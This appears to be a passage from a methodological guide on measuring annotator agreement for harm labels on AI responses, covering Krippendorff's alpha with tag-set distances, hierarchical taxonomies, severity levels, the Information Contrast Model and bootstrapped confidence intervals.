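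| 1 | 0.459 | 0.518 | 0.574 | 0.627 | 0.567 |
| 5 | 0.596 | 0.649 | 0.697 | 0.740 | 0.615 |
| 95 | 0.692 | 0.738 | 0.777 | 0.811 | 0.662 |
| Limit | 0.700 | 0.744 | 0.783 | 0.817 | 0.667 |

The same two annotators, with the same habits, would get a Jaccard alpha of 0.458 on a collection of harmful responses and 0.777 on a sample that is 95% safe. Readers can't compare alphas from two projects without knowing the share of safe responses in each.

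The calculation for Jaccard distance shows where the increase comes from. The distances on R2, R3 and R5 add up to 2.167, so with n safe responses the observed disagreement is 2.167/(5 + n). The pool contains ten non-empty sets and 2n empty ones. The distances between the non-empty sets add up to 36, and the 20n pairs of an empty and a non-empty set each add 1. Dividing by the number of pairs gives the expected disagreement, and alpha simplifies to

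alpha = 1 − 2.167 × (9 + 2n) / (36 + 20n).

With 95 safe responses, pairs in which exactly one set is empty contribute 1,900 of the 1,936 in the denominator, or 98%. Most of the disagreement expected by chance is therefore about whether a response is harmful at all. A and B never disagree about that, so their agreement looks high compared with chance even when they name different harms.

If the annotators agree on which responses are unsafe, the limit for the first four distances is 1 minus half the average distance on those responses. This average is at most 1, so the limit is at least 0.5. Alpha would therefore approach 0.5 for two annotators who always agree on whether a response is harmful but never choose a category in common. Under Hamming distance, alpha approaches the positive agreement for all boxes together, which is 0 for these annotators.

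### Detecting harm and naming it

Alpha for tag sets combines two abilities, noticing that a response is harmful and identifying the harms. For the first four distances and a large sample, it is

alpha = 1 − (d + b × w) / (2u(1 − u) + u² × E).

Here d is the share of responses in which only one annotator found harm, b is the share in which both did, and w is the average distance between their sets when both did. u is the share of sets that are non-empty, and E is the average distance between two random non-empty sets. The terms d and 2u(1 − u) concern detection, and the other two concern naming. When harm is rare, u² is tiny, so detection accounts for most of the expected disagreement.

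Detection errors then have a large effect. If A also ticked violence for five of the 95 safe responses and B did not, Jaccard alpha would fall from 0.777 to 0.500. It would be about as low if A and B agreed on every safe response but shared no category on any of the five harmful ones, so a reader can't tell from alpha alone which kind of disagreement occurred.

Changing the distance does not solve this, because none of the five distances treats a missed harm as worse than a misnamed one. If one annotator ticks violence and the other finds no harm, the Jaccard distance is 1, the same as for privacy against crime on R5. For a filter that blocks every harmful response, the first disagreement is worse, because it decides whether users see the text. Hamming distance is 1/5 for the missed violence and 2/5 for the swap, which is the wrong order for such a filter. With a safe box on the form, both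 would be 2/6.

### Two coefficients instead of one

A better solution is to measure agreement on whether a response is harmful separately from agreement on the harm categories. The first stage reduces each tag set to safe or unsafe and calculates alpha for these labels over all responses. The second stage calculates set alpha, for example with Jaccard distance, from the non-empty sets only. With more than two annotators, it compares only those who found harm in the same response.

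In the worked example, the first-stage coefficient is 1 and the second-stage coefficient is 0.458. The number of safe responses in the sample does not affect the second coefficient. Adding the five responses that only A flagged lowers the first to exactly 0 and does not change the second. A reader given only the single Jaccard alpha of 0.169 could not tell that the annotators agree somewhat on the names of harms but no better than chance on where harm occurs.

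Krippendorff (2014), in *Agreement when Unitizing and Coding Finite Continua*, makes the same split for a different task, in which observers mark relevant passages in a continuous text and assign a value to each. Unmarked text corresponds to safe responses. In an example with two observers, alpha is 0.343 when unmarked text counts as a value of its own, 0.337 when the only distinction is between marked and unmarked text, and 0.459 for the values where both observers marked something. The last figure uses only 60 of 152 units of text length, or 39% (the paper gives 29%). Krippendorff considers it justified to leave out the rest because the second coefficient covers it.

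ATLAS.ti, a program for analysing interviews and other texts, also reports separate coefficients. As González-Prieto and colleagues explain, one measures whether coders agree on which passages deserve any code. Others measure agreement on the choice of code and ignore passages that fewer than two coders coded. The first coefficient is useless if a researcher has selected the passages in advance and requires a code for each, or if a harm project gives annotators only responses already known to be harmful. Teams should not copy the published formula for several codes per passage, because it pairs every code from one coder with every code from the other. Two identical sets {V, C} therefore produce as many mismatches as matches, a problem that a set distance avoids.

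### Selection in the second stage

The second stage includes only responses that at least two annotators found harmful, and these tend to be the obvious cases. Suppose a sample has 50 blatantly harmful responses and 50 subtly harmful ones, and each of two annotators independently notices harm in 95% of the blatant responses and 50% of the subtle ones. Both notice it in about 45 blatant and 12.5 subtle responses, so subtle cases make up 22% of the second stage, compared with half of the sample. If the average set distance is 0.2 for blatant harm and 0.6 for subtle harm, the observed disagreement in the second stage is 0.29. It would be 0.40 if both annotators had named the harms in all 100 responses and the average distances had stayed the same.

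Better detection can therefore lower the second coefficient. If training raises the detection of subtle harm to 80%, subtle cases grow to 41% of the second stage and the observed disagreement rises to 0.37. With an expected disagreement of 0.8 both before and after training, alpha drops from 0.64 to 0.54, even though the annotators miss fewer harms and are as good at naming them as before.

The number of harms in a response also affects whether it reaches the second stage. A response with one harm drops out if either annotator misses it, while a response with three stays in and counts as a partial disagreement if one annotator misses one of them. Suppose, as before, that each annotator notices any given harm with probability 0.8 and never ticks a wrong category. Both annotators then find something in 64% of the responses with one harm and 98% of those with three. All the single-harm responses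 in the second stage are perfect matches, because the 36% that one or both annotators missed have been excluded.

A team should therefore publish both coefficients, along with the number of responses that both annotators, only one, or neither called unsafe. It can also list the categories ticked in responses that only one annotator flagged, which shows whether the missing cases are mostly of one kind. To reduce the selection, the team can show both annotators every response that either of them flagged and ask which harms it would involve if it were harmful. The team should calculate agreement on those answers separately, because the annotators can infer from the question that someone saw a harm.

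## Harm taxonomies with several levels

On R5, A ticked privacy and B ticked crime. The Jaccard distance is 1, the same as if B had ticked self-harm, although privacy is easier to confuse with crime than with self-harm. Many harm taxonomies group similar categories under a broader parent category. Suppose the five categories have three parents. Hostility covers violence and hate, wrongdoing covers crime and privacy, and self-injury covers only self-harm. Two categories with the same parent are siblings.

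Annotators often agree less at the narrow level than at the broad one. For *GENDIS* (2026), a collection of 9,600 YouTube comments from India, Kenya and Nigeria, annotators judged whether a comment concerned gender and, if so, whether its stance was negative, positive or neutral. They agreed less on the second question. *Explaining Matters* (2025) reports that when three annotators chose among the narrow categories of a sexism taxonomy, all three chose the same one only 15% of the time on average. Within one broad group, the share was 28.9% for casual slurs and 0% for backhanded compliments.

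### Adding the parents or keeping only the parents

The simplest remedy is to replace each category with its parent before calculating alpha. If an annotator ticked two categories with the same parent, they become a single tag. Krippendorff (2004), in *Measuring the Reliability of Qualitative Text Analysis Data*, describes this kind of recoding and suggests evaluating each level of a hierarchy separately.

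A milder remedy keeps the narrow categories and adds their parents to each annotator's set. A's set for R5 becomes {privacy, wrongdoing} and B's becomes {crime, wrongdoing}. The two sets share one of three tags, so the Jaccard distance is 2/3 instead of 1.

| Tags compared | R2 | R3 | R5 | Observed disagreement | Expected disagreement | Jaccard alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow categories | 0.500 | 0.667 | 1 | 0.361 | 0.848 | 0.574 |
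| Narrow categories and parents | 0.333 | 0.600 | 0.667 | 0.267 | 0.812 | 0.671 |
| Parents only | 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.083 | 0.750 | 0.889 |

Rolling up removes the disagreements on R2 and R5. On R3, A found both hostility and wrongdoing while B found only wrongdoing, so half a disagreement remains. The 0.889 is a fair figure for a team that only reports how many responses involve each broad type of harm. It can't be used to judge whether privacy labels are good enough to train a privacy filter.

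Adding the parents is a compromise between the other two rows, and the parents' weight determines how close it is to each. If each parent has weight w and each narrow category has weight 1, the distance between two siblings is 2/(2 + w). Doubling the parents' weight raises alpha from 0.671 to 0.723, and a very large weight brings it to 0.889.

Parent tags are also useful when the form lets annotators tick a parent without choosing a child. If one annotator ticks only hostility and the other ticks only its child, violence, the flat distance between them is 1, the same as for unrelated tags. Adding the parent changes the second set to {violence, hostility} and reduces the distance to 0.5.

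### Why merging categories can lower agreement

Rolling up merges categories, which can raise or lower Jaccard alpha. Merging can remove disagreements, but it also makes random annotations more alike, which lowers the expected disagreement. If a team merged hate and self-harm, which A and B never confuse, the observed disagreement would stay at 0.361 while the expected disagreement fell from 0.848 to 0.803, so alpha would drop from 0.574 to 0.550. Merging crime and privacy instead would raise alpha to 0.788.

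When annotators assign sets of tags, merging categories can increase the observed disagreement. Suppose one annotator ticks violence, hate and crime, and the other ticks violence and hate. They share two of three categories, so the Jaccard distance is 1/3. If violence and hate are then merged into hostility, and crime becomes part of wrongdoing, they share one of two categories and the distance rises to 1/2.

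For Cohen's kappa with one label per item, Warrens (2010), in *Cohen's kappa can always be increased and decreased by combining categories*, proved that both outcomes are always available. Apart from trivial cases, any table with at least three categories has one pair whose merger raises kappa and another whose merger lowers it. Merging two categories raises kappa if

(observed confusion of the two) ÷ (confusion expected by chance) > 1 − kappa.

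The right-hand side is the same ratio for all disagreements together. It is a weighted average of the ratios for each pair, so unless those ratios are all equal, at least one is above it and at least one is below it.

Warrens illustrates this with 200 couples who each chose one of three personality descriptions for their oldest child. Kappa was 0.492, so the threshold is 0.508.

| Merged descriptions | Observed confusion | Expected by chance | Ratio | Kappa after merging |
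|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 12% | 33% | 0.36 | 0.308 |
| 1 and 3 | 10% | 17% | 0.59 | 0.524 |
| 2 and 3 | 8% | 9% | 0.89 | 0.560 |

The couples confused descriptions 1 and 2 most often, yet merging the two lowers kappa. Both were common choices, so chance alone would have produced far more confusion between them than the couples showed.

Repeatedly merging categories can change kappa substantially. In data on the occupational status of 3,500 British fathers and sons, kappa was 0.182 with five categories. One series of mergers raised it to 0.406 and another lowered it to −0.282.

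*A family of multi-rater kappas that can always be increased and decreased* (Warrens, 2012) extended to three or more raters the proof that merging categories can raise or lower kappa. In one example, three pathologists sorted 118 tissue slides into five categories, with an average-pair kappa of 0.413. Merging some categories raised it to 0.573, while merging others lowered it to 0.367. One merger lowered the pairwise kappa from 0.468 to 0.440 but slightly raised the kappa that requires all three raters to agree, from 0.432 to 0.441.

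### Who sets the tree

A team that chooses the tree after seeing the annotations can change the agreement coefficient considerably through its choice of which categories to merge. There are fifteen ways to divide five categories into two pairs and a single category. Across these trees, the Jaccard alpha for A and B on the parent categories ranges from 0.484 to 0.889, and seven trees give a value below the 0.574 for the narrow categories. The tree used here happens to give the highest value. The lowest comes from pairing violence with self-harm and hate with crime.

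Even reasonable trees can give different alphas for the same annotations. A team might place privacy under hostility because publishing someone's address is often a form of harassment. Moving that category would lower the alpha for the parent categories from 0.889 to 0.766.

Building a tree by grouping the categories that annotators confuse will usually make their agreement look better than it is. *The effect of combining categories on Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein's S* (Warrens, 2012) likewise shows that merging categories on which annotators disagree considerably raises S, a coefficient with a fixed chance level. Warrens doubts that it is sound to revise categories on statistical grounds alone, since a more reliable set of categories may make less sense.

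The number of levels also affects alpha. If a team inserted a redundant level, so that every category had a parent and a grandparent covering the same group, adding all ancestors to the tag sets would raise alpha from 0.671 to 0.723. The extra level would have the same effect as doubling the parents' weight, even though the grouping had not changed.

The tree, like severity weights, is a policy choice, so a team should fix it in advance and publish the alpha for the narrow categories next to the result. The team should group categories by the consequences of confusing them. Confusing privacy with crime is a mild error if both go to the same reviewers and lead to the same action, but not if only one of them triggers a report to the authorities, however similar their definitions sound.

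### Kappa for categories that depend on a parent

Some forms show the narrow categories only after the annotator ticks their parent. An annotator who does not tick hostility therefore never decides about violence or hate, so it would be wrong to count those two blanks as decisions. Moons and Vandervieren's kappa accounts for this.

Their formula for a flat list starts with each category separately. For each one, O is the raw agreement, E is the pooled baseline p² + (1 − p)², and w is a weight that the user chooses. Then

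kappa = Σ w(O − E) / Σ w(1 − E),

where the sums run over all categories. With one label per item and equal weights, this is Fleiss' kappa. With several labels and equal weights, it is Menzner and Leidner's pooled coefficient, which is 0.528 for A and B. Moons and Vandervieren write in a footnote that their kappa is not a weighted average of the category kappas. It is one, with weights w(1 − E), as Menzner and Leidner's derivation makes clear.

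For a hierarchy, the formula counts how many annotators could have ticked each category. Let s be that number for a given response and x the number who did tick it. Every annotator can tick a parent, but only those who ticked the parent can tick its children. The observed agreement for a category is

O = Σ [x(x − 1) + (s − x)(s − x − 1)] / Σ s(s − 1),

where the sums run over the responses. E has the same form as before, but p is now the total of x divided by the total of s. If only one annotator ticked the parent, the response adds nothing to O for the children because there is no pair to compare. The disagreement counts once, at the parent.

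A narrow category that was available only a few times should not affect the result as much as a parent that was always available. Suppose just two annotators could tick a category, on one response, and they disagreed. Its O would be 0 and its E would be 0.5, and that single dispute could pull down the whole coefficient. Moons and Vandervieren therefore multiply each category's weight by φ, the share of all annotations in which the category was available:

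kappa = Σ wφ(O − E) / Σ wφ(1 − E).

If A and B had used such a form and chosen the same categories, the calculation with equal weights would be as follows.

| Category | Available (of 12) | Ticked | O | E | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostility | 12 | 5 | 0.833 | 0.514 | 1 |
| Wrongdoing | 12 | 6 | 1 | 0.500 | 1 |
| Self-injury | 12 | 2 | 1 | 0.722 | 1 |
| Violence | 5 | 4 | 0.500 | 0.680 | 0.417 |
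| Hate | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0.520 | 0.417 |
| Crime | 6 | 5 | 0.667 | 0.722 | 0.500 |
| Privacy | 6 | 2 | 0.333 | 0.556 | 0.500 |
| Self-harm | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.167 |

Kappa is 0.553 overall, 0.868 for the three parents alone and −0.020 for the five children alone. A and B agree well on the broad type of harm, but once they have both chosen a parent, they agree on its children no better than chance. The overall kappa does not show this difference. It also depends on the weights, and rises to 0.677 if parents count twice as much as children.

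Self-harm adds nothing to either sum, because an annotator who ticks a parent with only one child has no real choice left.

Moons and Vandervieren developed their kappa for marking mathematics exams. In their example, three teachers tick feedback items for six students' drawings. The first three items concern two points and the auxiliary lines. A fourth item is available only if the teacher has ticked the items for both points, and a fifth only if the teacher has ticked the fourth. An item's weight depends on how many marks it adds or takes away, and the item with the most marks gets a weight of 1. The item about auxiliary lines doesn't affect the grade, but it gets a weight of 0.5 because students still see it as feedback. The resulting kappa is 0.69.

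The proportional overlap method gives 0.602 for the same data. It ignores the weights and the hierarchy, and Moons and Vandervieren point out that it also fails on one student. Two teachers ticked nothing for this student, so the overlap between their sets is 0/0, and the method leaves the student out of the observed agreement. Moons and Vandervieren conclude that ignoring joint omissions can be as unsatisfactory as counting them.

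Counting two empty sets as a match solves the last problem without counting every blank box. The student then stays in the calculation, and the overlap kappa falls from 0.602 to 0.537 because the third teacher did tick an item. A weighted Jaccard distance with parent tags addresses much of the other criticism. But unlike Moons and Vandervieren's kappa, it can't distinguish a category that an annotator rejected from one that the form never offered.

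They also applied the flat formula to the 27 child psychiatry cases and got 0.375. This is higher than the 0.27 from proportional overlap, though they call it much lower. The two coefficients measure different things because only the flat formula counts joint omissions.

Their kappa is the best choice for forms that show narrow categories only after the annotator ticks the parent category. If the form shows all narrow categories at once, annotators could have ticked any of them, so treating the blanks as unavailable would discard decisions not to tick a category.

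### Distances along the tree

An alternative to adding tags is to measure the path length between two categories, which is the number of links between them in the tree. Violence and hate are two links apart, via hostility. Violence and crime are four links apart, via hostility, the root and wrongdoing. Dividing by the longest path length, which is four here, gives a distance of 0.5 for siblings and 1 for unrelated categories.

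Other measures use the lowest common ancestor, the most specific category that includes both categories being compared. In a common version by Wu and Palmer, similarity is twice the ancestor's depth divided by the sum of the two categories' depths. If the root has depth 0, the similarity is (2 × 1)/(2 + 2), or 0.5, for violence and hate, and 0 for violence and crime. In this small tree, both methods give the same distances.

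Link counts and Wu and Palmer's distance differ in deeper trees. Two categories directly below the root are two links apart, and so are two siblings at depth four, such as instructions for two similar weapons. Wu and Palmer's distance is 1 for the first pair and 0.25 for the second, which is usually more sensible because the second pair has much more in common.

Amigó and Delgado (2022) point out in *Evaluating Extreme Hierarchical Multi-label Classification* that neither links nor depth reliably show how specific a category is. For example, a category just below the root may be rarer than one at the bottom of a long branch. They also note that measures based on links or depth compare single categories and are hard to extend to sets of categories.

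Two annotators' sets often differ in size, so a distance between sets needs a rule for the extra categories. Nearest matching takes each category in either set, finds the closest category in the other set, and averages these distances. On R2, A ticked hate, and B ticked hate and violence. The two hate tags match exactly and violence is half a unit from hate, so the three distances are 0, 0 and 0.5, and their average is 0.167.

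One-to-one matching pairs each category with at most one category from the other set, keeping the total distance between partners as small as possible. The distance between the sets is twice that total, plus 1 for each unmatched category, divided by the sum of the two set sizes. On R2, hate is paired with hate and violence is unmatched, so the distance is 1/3. If all different categories were a distance of 1 apart, both methods would give the Dice distance.

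| Method | R2 | R3 | R5 | Observed disagreement | Expected disagreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice distance, no tree | 0.333 | 0.500 | 1 | 0.306 | 0.818 | 0.627 |
| One-to-one matching | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.222 | 0.780 | 0.715 |
| Nearest matching | 0.167 | 0.375 | 0.500 | 0.174 | 0.761 | 0.772 |

Nearest matching penalizes over-tagging too little. If a parent category has ten children, and one annotator ticks one of them while the other ticks all ten, the distance is only 0.41, compared with 0.82 under one-to-one matching. One-to-one matching suits harm annotation better because it treats a swap between siblings as a mild disagreement but still counts an additional harm in full.

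Projects that want such a distance may have to program it themselves. *From Variance to Invariance* (2026), which measures agreement on graphs drawn from texts, adapted existing code for alpha and added distances for nodes, edges and whole graphs because no public version existed. *Measuring Annotator Agreement Generally across Complex Structured, Multi-object, and Free-text Annotation Tasks* (Braylan, Alonso and Lease, 2022) studied seven kinds of annotation and found that choosing a distance is one of the main obstacles to using alpha for them. For most harm taxonomies, adding the parent categories and using Jaccard distance is easier to explain and automatically handles sets of unequal size.

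### The Information Contrast Model

Amigó and Delgado propose the Information Contrast Model (ICM), which measures closeness by how rare the shared categories are. Researchers have used it mainly to score classifiers. For that task, *Revisiting Hierarchical Text Classification* (2024) also calls for metrics that penalise distant errors more, and it describes the evaluation of hierarchical labels as an open research area.

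The model starts from the information content of a category, IC = −log₂ P, where P is the share of items in the category or any of its descendants. A category that covers half the items has an information content of 1, and one that covers a thousandth has about 10. For two categories together, one adds their information contents and subtracts that of their lowest common ancestor, so as not to count it twice. Larger sets follow the same principle. For tag sets X and Y,

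ICM = 2 × IC(X) + 2 × IC(Y) − 3 × IC(X ∪ Y).

With a flat list, the score is the information content of the categories both sides chose minus that of the categories only one side chose. In a tree, sibling categories get partial credit because they share a parent.

In the worked example, the shares across all twelve annotations give privacy an information content of 2.58, crime 1.26 and their parent 1. The score for R5 is therefore 3 × 1 − 2.58 − 1.26, or about −0.85. If B had ticked violence, whose only common ancestor with privacy is the root, the score would have been −4.17.

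| | R1 | R2 | R3 | R4 | R5 | R6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICM | 2.85 | 2.26 | −1.91 | 2.58 | −0.85 | 0 |

R1, R4 and R6 are all perfect matches but have different scores. Two annotators who correctly find no harm get 0, and agreement on a rare harm scores higher than agreement on a common one. R3 scores below R5, even though A and B share a category on R3 and none on R5. This is because agreement on crime, the most common category, raises the score only a little, while the unmatched violence and privacy tags lower it by more.

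Amigó and Delgado tested ICM and other metrics by adding errors to copies of a synthetic set of correct labels and checking whether each metric gave the higher score to the copy with the milder errors. ICM did so in every trial when the copies differed in how close the wrong categories were to the correct ones in the tree, or in how rare the affected categories were. An F-measure that adds all ancestors to each label set before comparing them, much like Dice distance with parent tags, also passed the tree test every time but did no better than chance on rarity. ICM succeeded in 75% of trials when the copies differed in whether errors were concentrated on items with many labels.

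The EXIST shared tasks, in which research teams compete to detect sexism on social networks, use ICM as their official metric. Their taxonomy first separates sexist from non-sexist content, then divides sexist content into five categories, such as objectification and sexual violence. Several categories can apply at once. The organisers argue that confusing sexist with non-sexist content is a worse error than confusing two kinds of sexism, and that the ordinary F1 score ignores this difference. For the 2024 edition, six people of different genders and age groups annotated each meme (Plaza, Carrillo-de-Albornoz et al., 2024, *Overview of EXIST 2024*). The organisers used ICM to compare the systems' output with labels derived from these annotations, not to measure how well the six people agreed.

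ICM is not chance-corrected. It uses category frequencies to set each category's weight, but it does not subtract the score that random annotation would produce. Amigó and Delgado's test on hospital discharge reports shows the consequence. A program that never assigned a code scored −2.21, and one that gave every report the same code scored −8.62. Neither program used the content of the reports, so a chance-corrected coefficient should put both near or below 0. The normalised scores on an EXIST leaderboard aren't chance-corrected either. They are consistent with a simple rescaling in which the correct labels get 1 and an ICM of 0 becomes 0.5.

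However, the model can supply a distance for alpha. The information that two tag sets do not share is 2 × IC(X ∪ Y) − IC(X) − IC(Y), which is 0 for identical sets. This distance can exceed 1, but dividing it by a constant would not change alpha. For A and B, the average distance is 0.890 within responses and 3.175 over random pairs, so alpha is 0.720. This version gives rare harms somewhat more influence. A category with a prevalence of 0.1% has three times the information content of one with 10%, far less than the ninetyfold weight that self-harm needed in the earlier Hamming distance example.

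### Severity levels

Some taxonomies divide a category by severity. *Lost in Localization* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) introduces RabakBench, a safety benchmark for the languages of Singapore. Four of its six harm categories have two levels. Self-harm, for example, has a first level for ideation and a second for self-harming actions or suicide. The other two categories, insults and physical violence, have no levels.

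Levels are ordered values within a category, so they need different treatment from sibling categories. Suppose annotators A and B both find self-harm on R4, but A chooses level 1 and B chooses level 2. A flat distance that makes each level a separate category treats this as complete disagreement, and the Jaccard alpha for all six responses falls from 0.574 to 0.389. A better method treats level 2 as including level 1. A's tag set is then {self-harm at level 1 or above}, and B's also contains the tag "self-harm at level 2", so the distance is 0.5 and alpha is 0.481.

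With three or more levels, the distance under this method grows with the number of steps between two annotators' choices. The Jaccard distance is 1/2 between levels 1 and 2, and 2/3 between levels 1 and 3. Each step counts equally unless a team gives the additional tags different weights.

A taxonomy's levels may not follow the order of severity, so the order needs checking. In RabakBench's category for other misconduct, level 1 is "not socially acceptable" and level 2 is "illegal". Some legal acts do far more harm than some illegal ones, so two annotators who agree on severity may still choose different levels because they disagree about the law. Levels are also hard to compare across categories, since level 2 for sexual content may not be as serious as level 2 for self-harm.

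For a single category, a common choice is Cohen's weighted kappa with linear weights, in which a disagreement of two levels counts twice as much as a disagreement of one level. *Cohen's linearly weighted kappa is a weighted average of 2x2 kappas* (Warrens, 2011) shows that this coefficient is a weighted average of the kappas obtained by splitting the scale in two at each possible point.

| | B: none | B: level 1 | B: level 2 |
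|---|---|---|---|
| A: none | 160 | 5 | 0 |
| A: level 1 | 5 | 10 | 6 |
| A: level 2 | 0 | 6 | 8 |

The weighted kappa is 0.737. Cutting the scale between none and level 1 gives a kappa of 0.827, and cutting it between levels 1 and 2 gives 0.539. The annotators agree well on whether a response involves self-harm but much less on whether it is severe. For a team that blocks only level 2, the relevant figure is 0.539, and the weighted kappa overstates the reliability of its labels.

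Merging adjacent levels can raise agreement, as merging siblings can. *Additive kappa can be increased by combining adjacent categories* (Warrens, 2015) covers this case for another weighted kappa. In the table above, merging levels 1 and 2 would raise kappa from 0.737 to 0.827, but the team would then have no evidence about the cases it most needs to identify.

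## Sampling error, rare categories and cut-offs

Every coefficient so far describes only the responses that the annotators read. If A and B had read six other responses, the coefficients would have been different. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated so that over many repeated samples, 95% of the ranges would contain the value for the whole collection.

The sampling distribution of alpha is unknown, so researchers usually estimate its confidence interval by bootstrapping. A program draws many samples with replacement from the data, calculates alpha for each one, and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

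### Resampling pairs or whole responses

Krippendorff's bootstrap resamples pairs of annotations. Alpha equals 1 minus a sum with one term for each pair of annotations of the same response. Each term is the pair's distance divided by the expected disagreement, scaled for the amount of data. To simulate one alpha, the program starts at 1 and subtracts as many randomly drawn terms as there are pairs. It repeats this 20,000 times. The share of simulated alphas below a chosen minimum estimates the risk that the true alpha is below that minimum.

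The expected disagreement keeps its original value throughout, because Krippendorff considers it generally more stable than the observed disagreement. The same procedure works for multi-valued alpha if tag sets replace single values. Drake's package can also produce bootstrapped estimates, according to *mvalpha0.5.1 package* (2025).

In the worked example, the bootstrap gives an interval from 0.18 to 0.90 around the Jaccard alpha of 0.574. Six responses therefore provide very little information about how well A and B agree in general.

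Krippendorff's method draws pairs of annotations, which is equivalent to drawing whole responses when there are only two annotators. With five annotators, each response has ten pairs, and these are not independent. If one annotator misses a harm that the other four see, four pairs disagree. The method treats these as four separate pieces of evidence, which makes the interval too narrow.

Zapf, Castell and colleagues (2016) tested the method on simulated samples of 100 items in *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*. Across their scenarios, its 95% intervals contained the true value a median of 60% of the time. Hughes (2021) gives a figure of 74% in *krippendorffsalpha*. If the estimates are roughly normally distributed, intervals with such low coverage are only 43% to 57% as wide as they should be.

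An interval that is too narrow can change a decision. *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) gives an example in which five observers rated how 40 newspaper articles portrayed an election candidate's chances. Alpha was 0.760, with an interval from 0.708 to 0.808, and the estimated risk that the true value was below 0.70 was about 1%. If the interval is too narrow by the factors above, the risk is between 10% and 17%.

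The alternative is to resample whole responses, each with all its annotations, and recalculate the expected disagreement every time. Zapf and colleagues tested this in 81 simulated scenarios with 50 to 200 items, three to ten raters and two to five categories. The confidence intervals contained the true value close to 95% of the time, although they did less well with small samples and with only three raters.

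Hughes also draws whole responses but keeps the expected disagreement fixed, reasoning that permuting the scores doesn't change it. But drawing with replacement, unlike permuting, changes the pool of annotations. A later paper, *Toward improved inference for Krippendorff's Alpha agreement coefficient* (2022), found that resampling rows of the data gave unacceptably low coverage, and that an improved bootstrap was still poor. It recommends a jackknife, which leaves out one item at a time and measures how much the estimate changes. The jackknife intervals had coverage very close to 95%.

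Leaving out one response at a time is still useful because it shows which responses the result depends on. Jaccard alpha for A and B ranges from 0.458 when either R4 or R6 is left out to 0.720 when R5 is left out. In Hughes's example of twelve items and four coders, removing the one item on which all four coders gave different values raises alpha from 0.74 to 0.86.

These simulations don't show which method is best for tag sets. For a sample of a few hundred responses, a sensible default is to draw whole responses and recalculate the expected disagreement.

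### Errors that the interval leaves out

| What the program draws | Expected disagreement | Errors it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of annotations | Fixed | Links between pairs from one response, uncertain category frequencies, choice of annotators |
| Whole responses | Fixed | Uncertain category frequencies, choice of annotators |
| Whole responses | Recalculated | Choice of annotators |
| Annotators | Recalculated | Choice of responses |

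The choice of annotators matters if a team will later hire others. Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, requires coders whose qualifications are common enough that others could replace them, and warns that two coders may not be enough. With only A and B, the team cannot calculate whether a third annotator would agree with them.

Resampling annotators works badly when there are few of them. If a program draws three times with replacement from three annotators, it gets three different people in only 6 of 27 equally likely outcomes. In the others, one annotator appears more than once and agrees perfectly with themselves, so the program has to discard those comparisons. Leaving out each annotator in turn is simpler, and Hughes's software can report the effect on alpha.

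Responses can also be related to each other. If a sample contains ten responses to each prompt, an annotator who misreads a prompt may get all ten wrong. In that case, the program should resample whole prompts, keeping all ten responses to each together. Menzner and Leidner likewise advise preserving the study's item and annotator structure when resampling.

### Ten ticks in a thousand responses

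A large sample can contain very little evidence about a rare harm. Suppose two annotators each tick self-harm for 10 of 1,000 responses, with 6 responses ticked by both. They disagree on 8 responses, so the observed disagreement is 0.008. Of their 2,000 decisions, 20 are ticks, which gives an expected disagreement of 0.0198. Alpha is 1 − 0.008/0.0198, or 0.60. If they had shared 7 responses instead of 6, alpha would have been 0.70.

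When a category is rare, alpha is close to positive agreement, so the 986 responses that neither annotator ticked hardly affect it. The effective sample is the 14 responses that at least one annotator ticked. Resampling whole responses gives an interval for alpha from about 0.28 to 0.82. The team would need about 6,500 responses to narrow this interval to 0.10 on either side of the estimate.

Perfect agreement is also hard to interpret. If both annotators had ticked the same ten responses, every resample with any ticks would give an alpha of 1, and Krippendorff states that bootstrapping does not apply in this case. But even if annotators disagreed on 26% of the responses that at least one of them ticks, which corresponds to an alpha of about 0.85, they would still agree on ten such responses in a row 5% of the time.

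Krippendorff advises, as Artstein and Poesio report, that each category should occur often enough to yield at least five chance agreements. If two annotators each tick a category at random on 10% of responses, they would both tick it on one response in 100, so 500 responses are enough. At a prevalence of 1%, the requirement rises to 50,000 responses, and at 0.1% to five million, which is more than a team would have annotated twice just to measure agreement.

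### Oversampling likely harmful responses

The usual solution is to oversample responses that an existing filter or keyword search marks as probably harmful. This provides more ticks, but it also changes alpha. Suppose each annotator independently ticks the box for 80% of the responses that contain a given harm and 1% of those that don't.

| | Random sample, 1% harmful | Enriched sample, 30% harmful |
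|---|---|---|
| Observed disagreement | 0.023 | 0.110 |
| Expected disagreement | 0.035 | 0.372 |
| Alpha | 0.35 | 0.70 |

The annotators are equally skilled in both samples. Observed disagreement is almost five times as high in the enriched sample as in the random one, but expected disagreement is more than ten times as high, so alpha doubles. Each value is correct for its own sample. Only 45% of the ticks are right in the random sample, compared with 97% in the enriched one.

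Oversampling can also lower alpha. Filters may pick out borderline cases, which annotators dispute more often than blatant ones. Fewer safe responses in the sample can lower alpha for whole tag sets, as they did for A and B.

Hayes and Krippendorff require the responses in an agreement study to be at least approximately a random sample of the data whose reliability is being assessed. According to Artstein and Poesio, Krippendorff also recommends that the sample contain examples of every category. When some harms are rare, a team can do both by oversampling them and then weighting each response by the inverse of its probability of selection when calculating both observed and expected disagreement.

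Weighting corrects the distortion, but the estimate is still uncertain. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 responses are harmful and, for simplicity, that the filter separates the two groups perfectly. If the team selects 300 harmful responses and 700 others, each harmful one represents 3.3 responses and each of the others represents 141. The weighted alpha is again 0.35 on average, but it depends heavily on about 14 disputes among the 700 ordinary responses. Each of these disputes counts 42 times as much as a dispute about a harmful response. A bootstrap should draw from the two groups separately and keep these weights.

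### Where 0.667 and 0.800 come from

Many papers compare their alpha with 0.667 and 0.800. Artstein and Poesio trace these cut-offs to Krippendorff's 1980 textbook on content analysis and point out that he described the lower one very cautiously. Carletta's influential 1996 paper brought them into computational linguistics, treating values above 0.8 as good reliability and values between 0.67 and 0.8 as enough for tentative conclusions. The textbook's 2004 edition, as quoted in Statistics How To's *Krippendorff’s Alpha Reliability Estimate*, gives 0.800 as the customary requirement and 0.667 as "the lowest conceivable limit". In the same edition, Krippendorff calls even 0.800 a pretty low standard.

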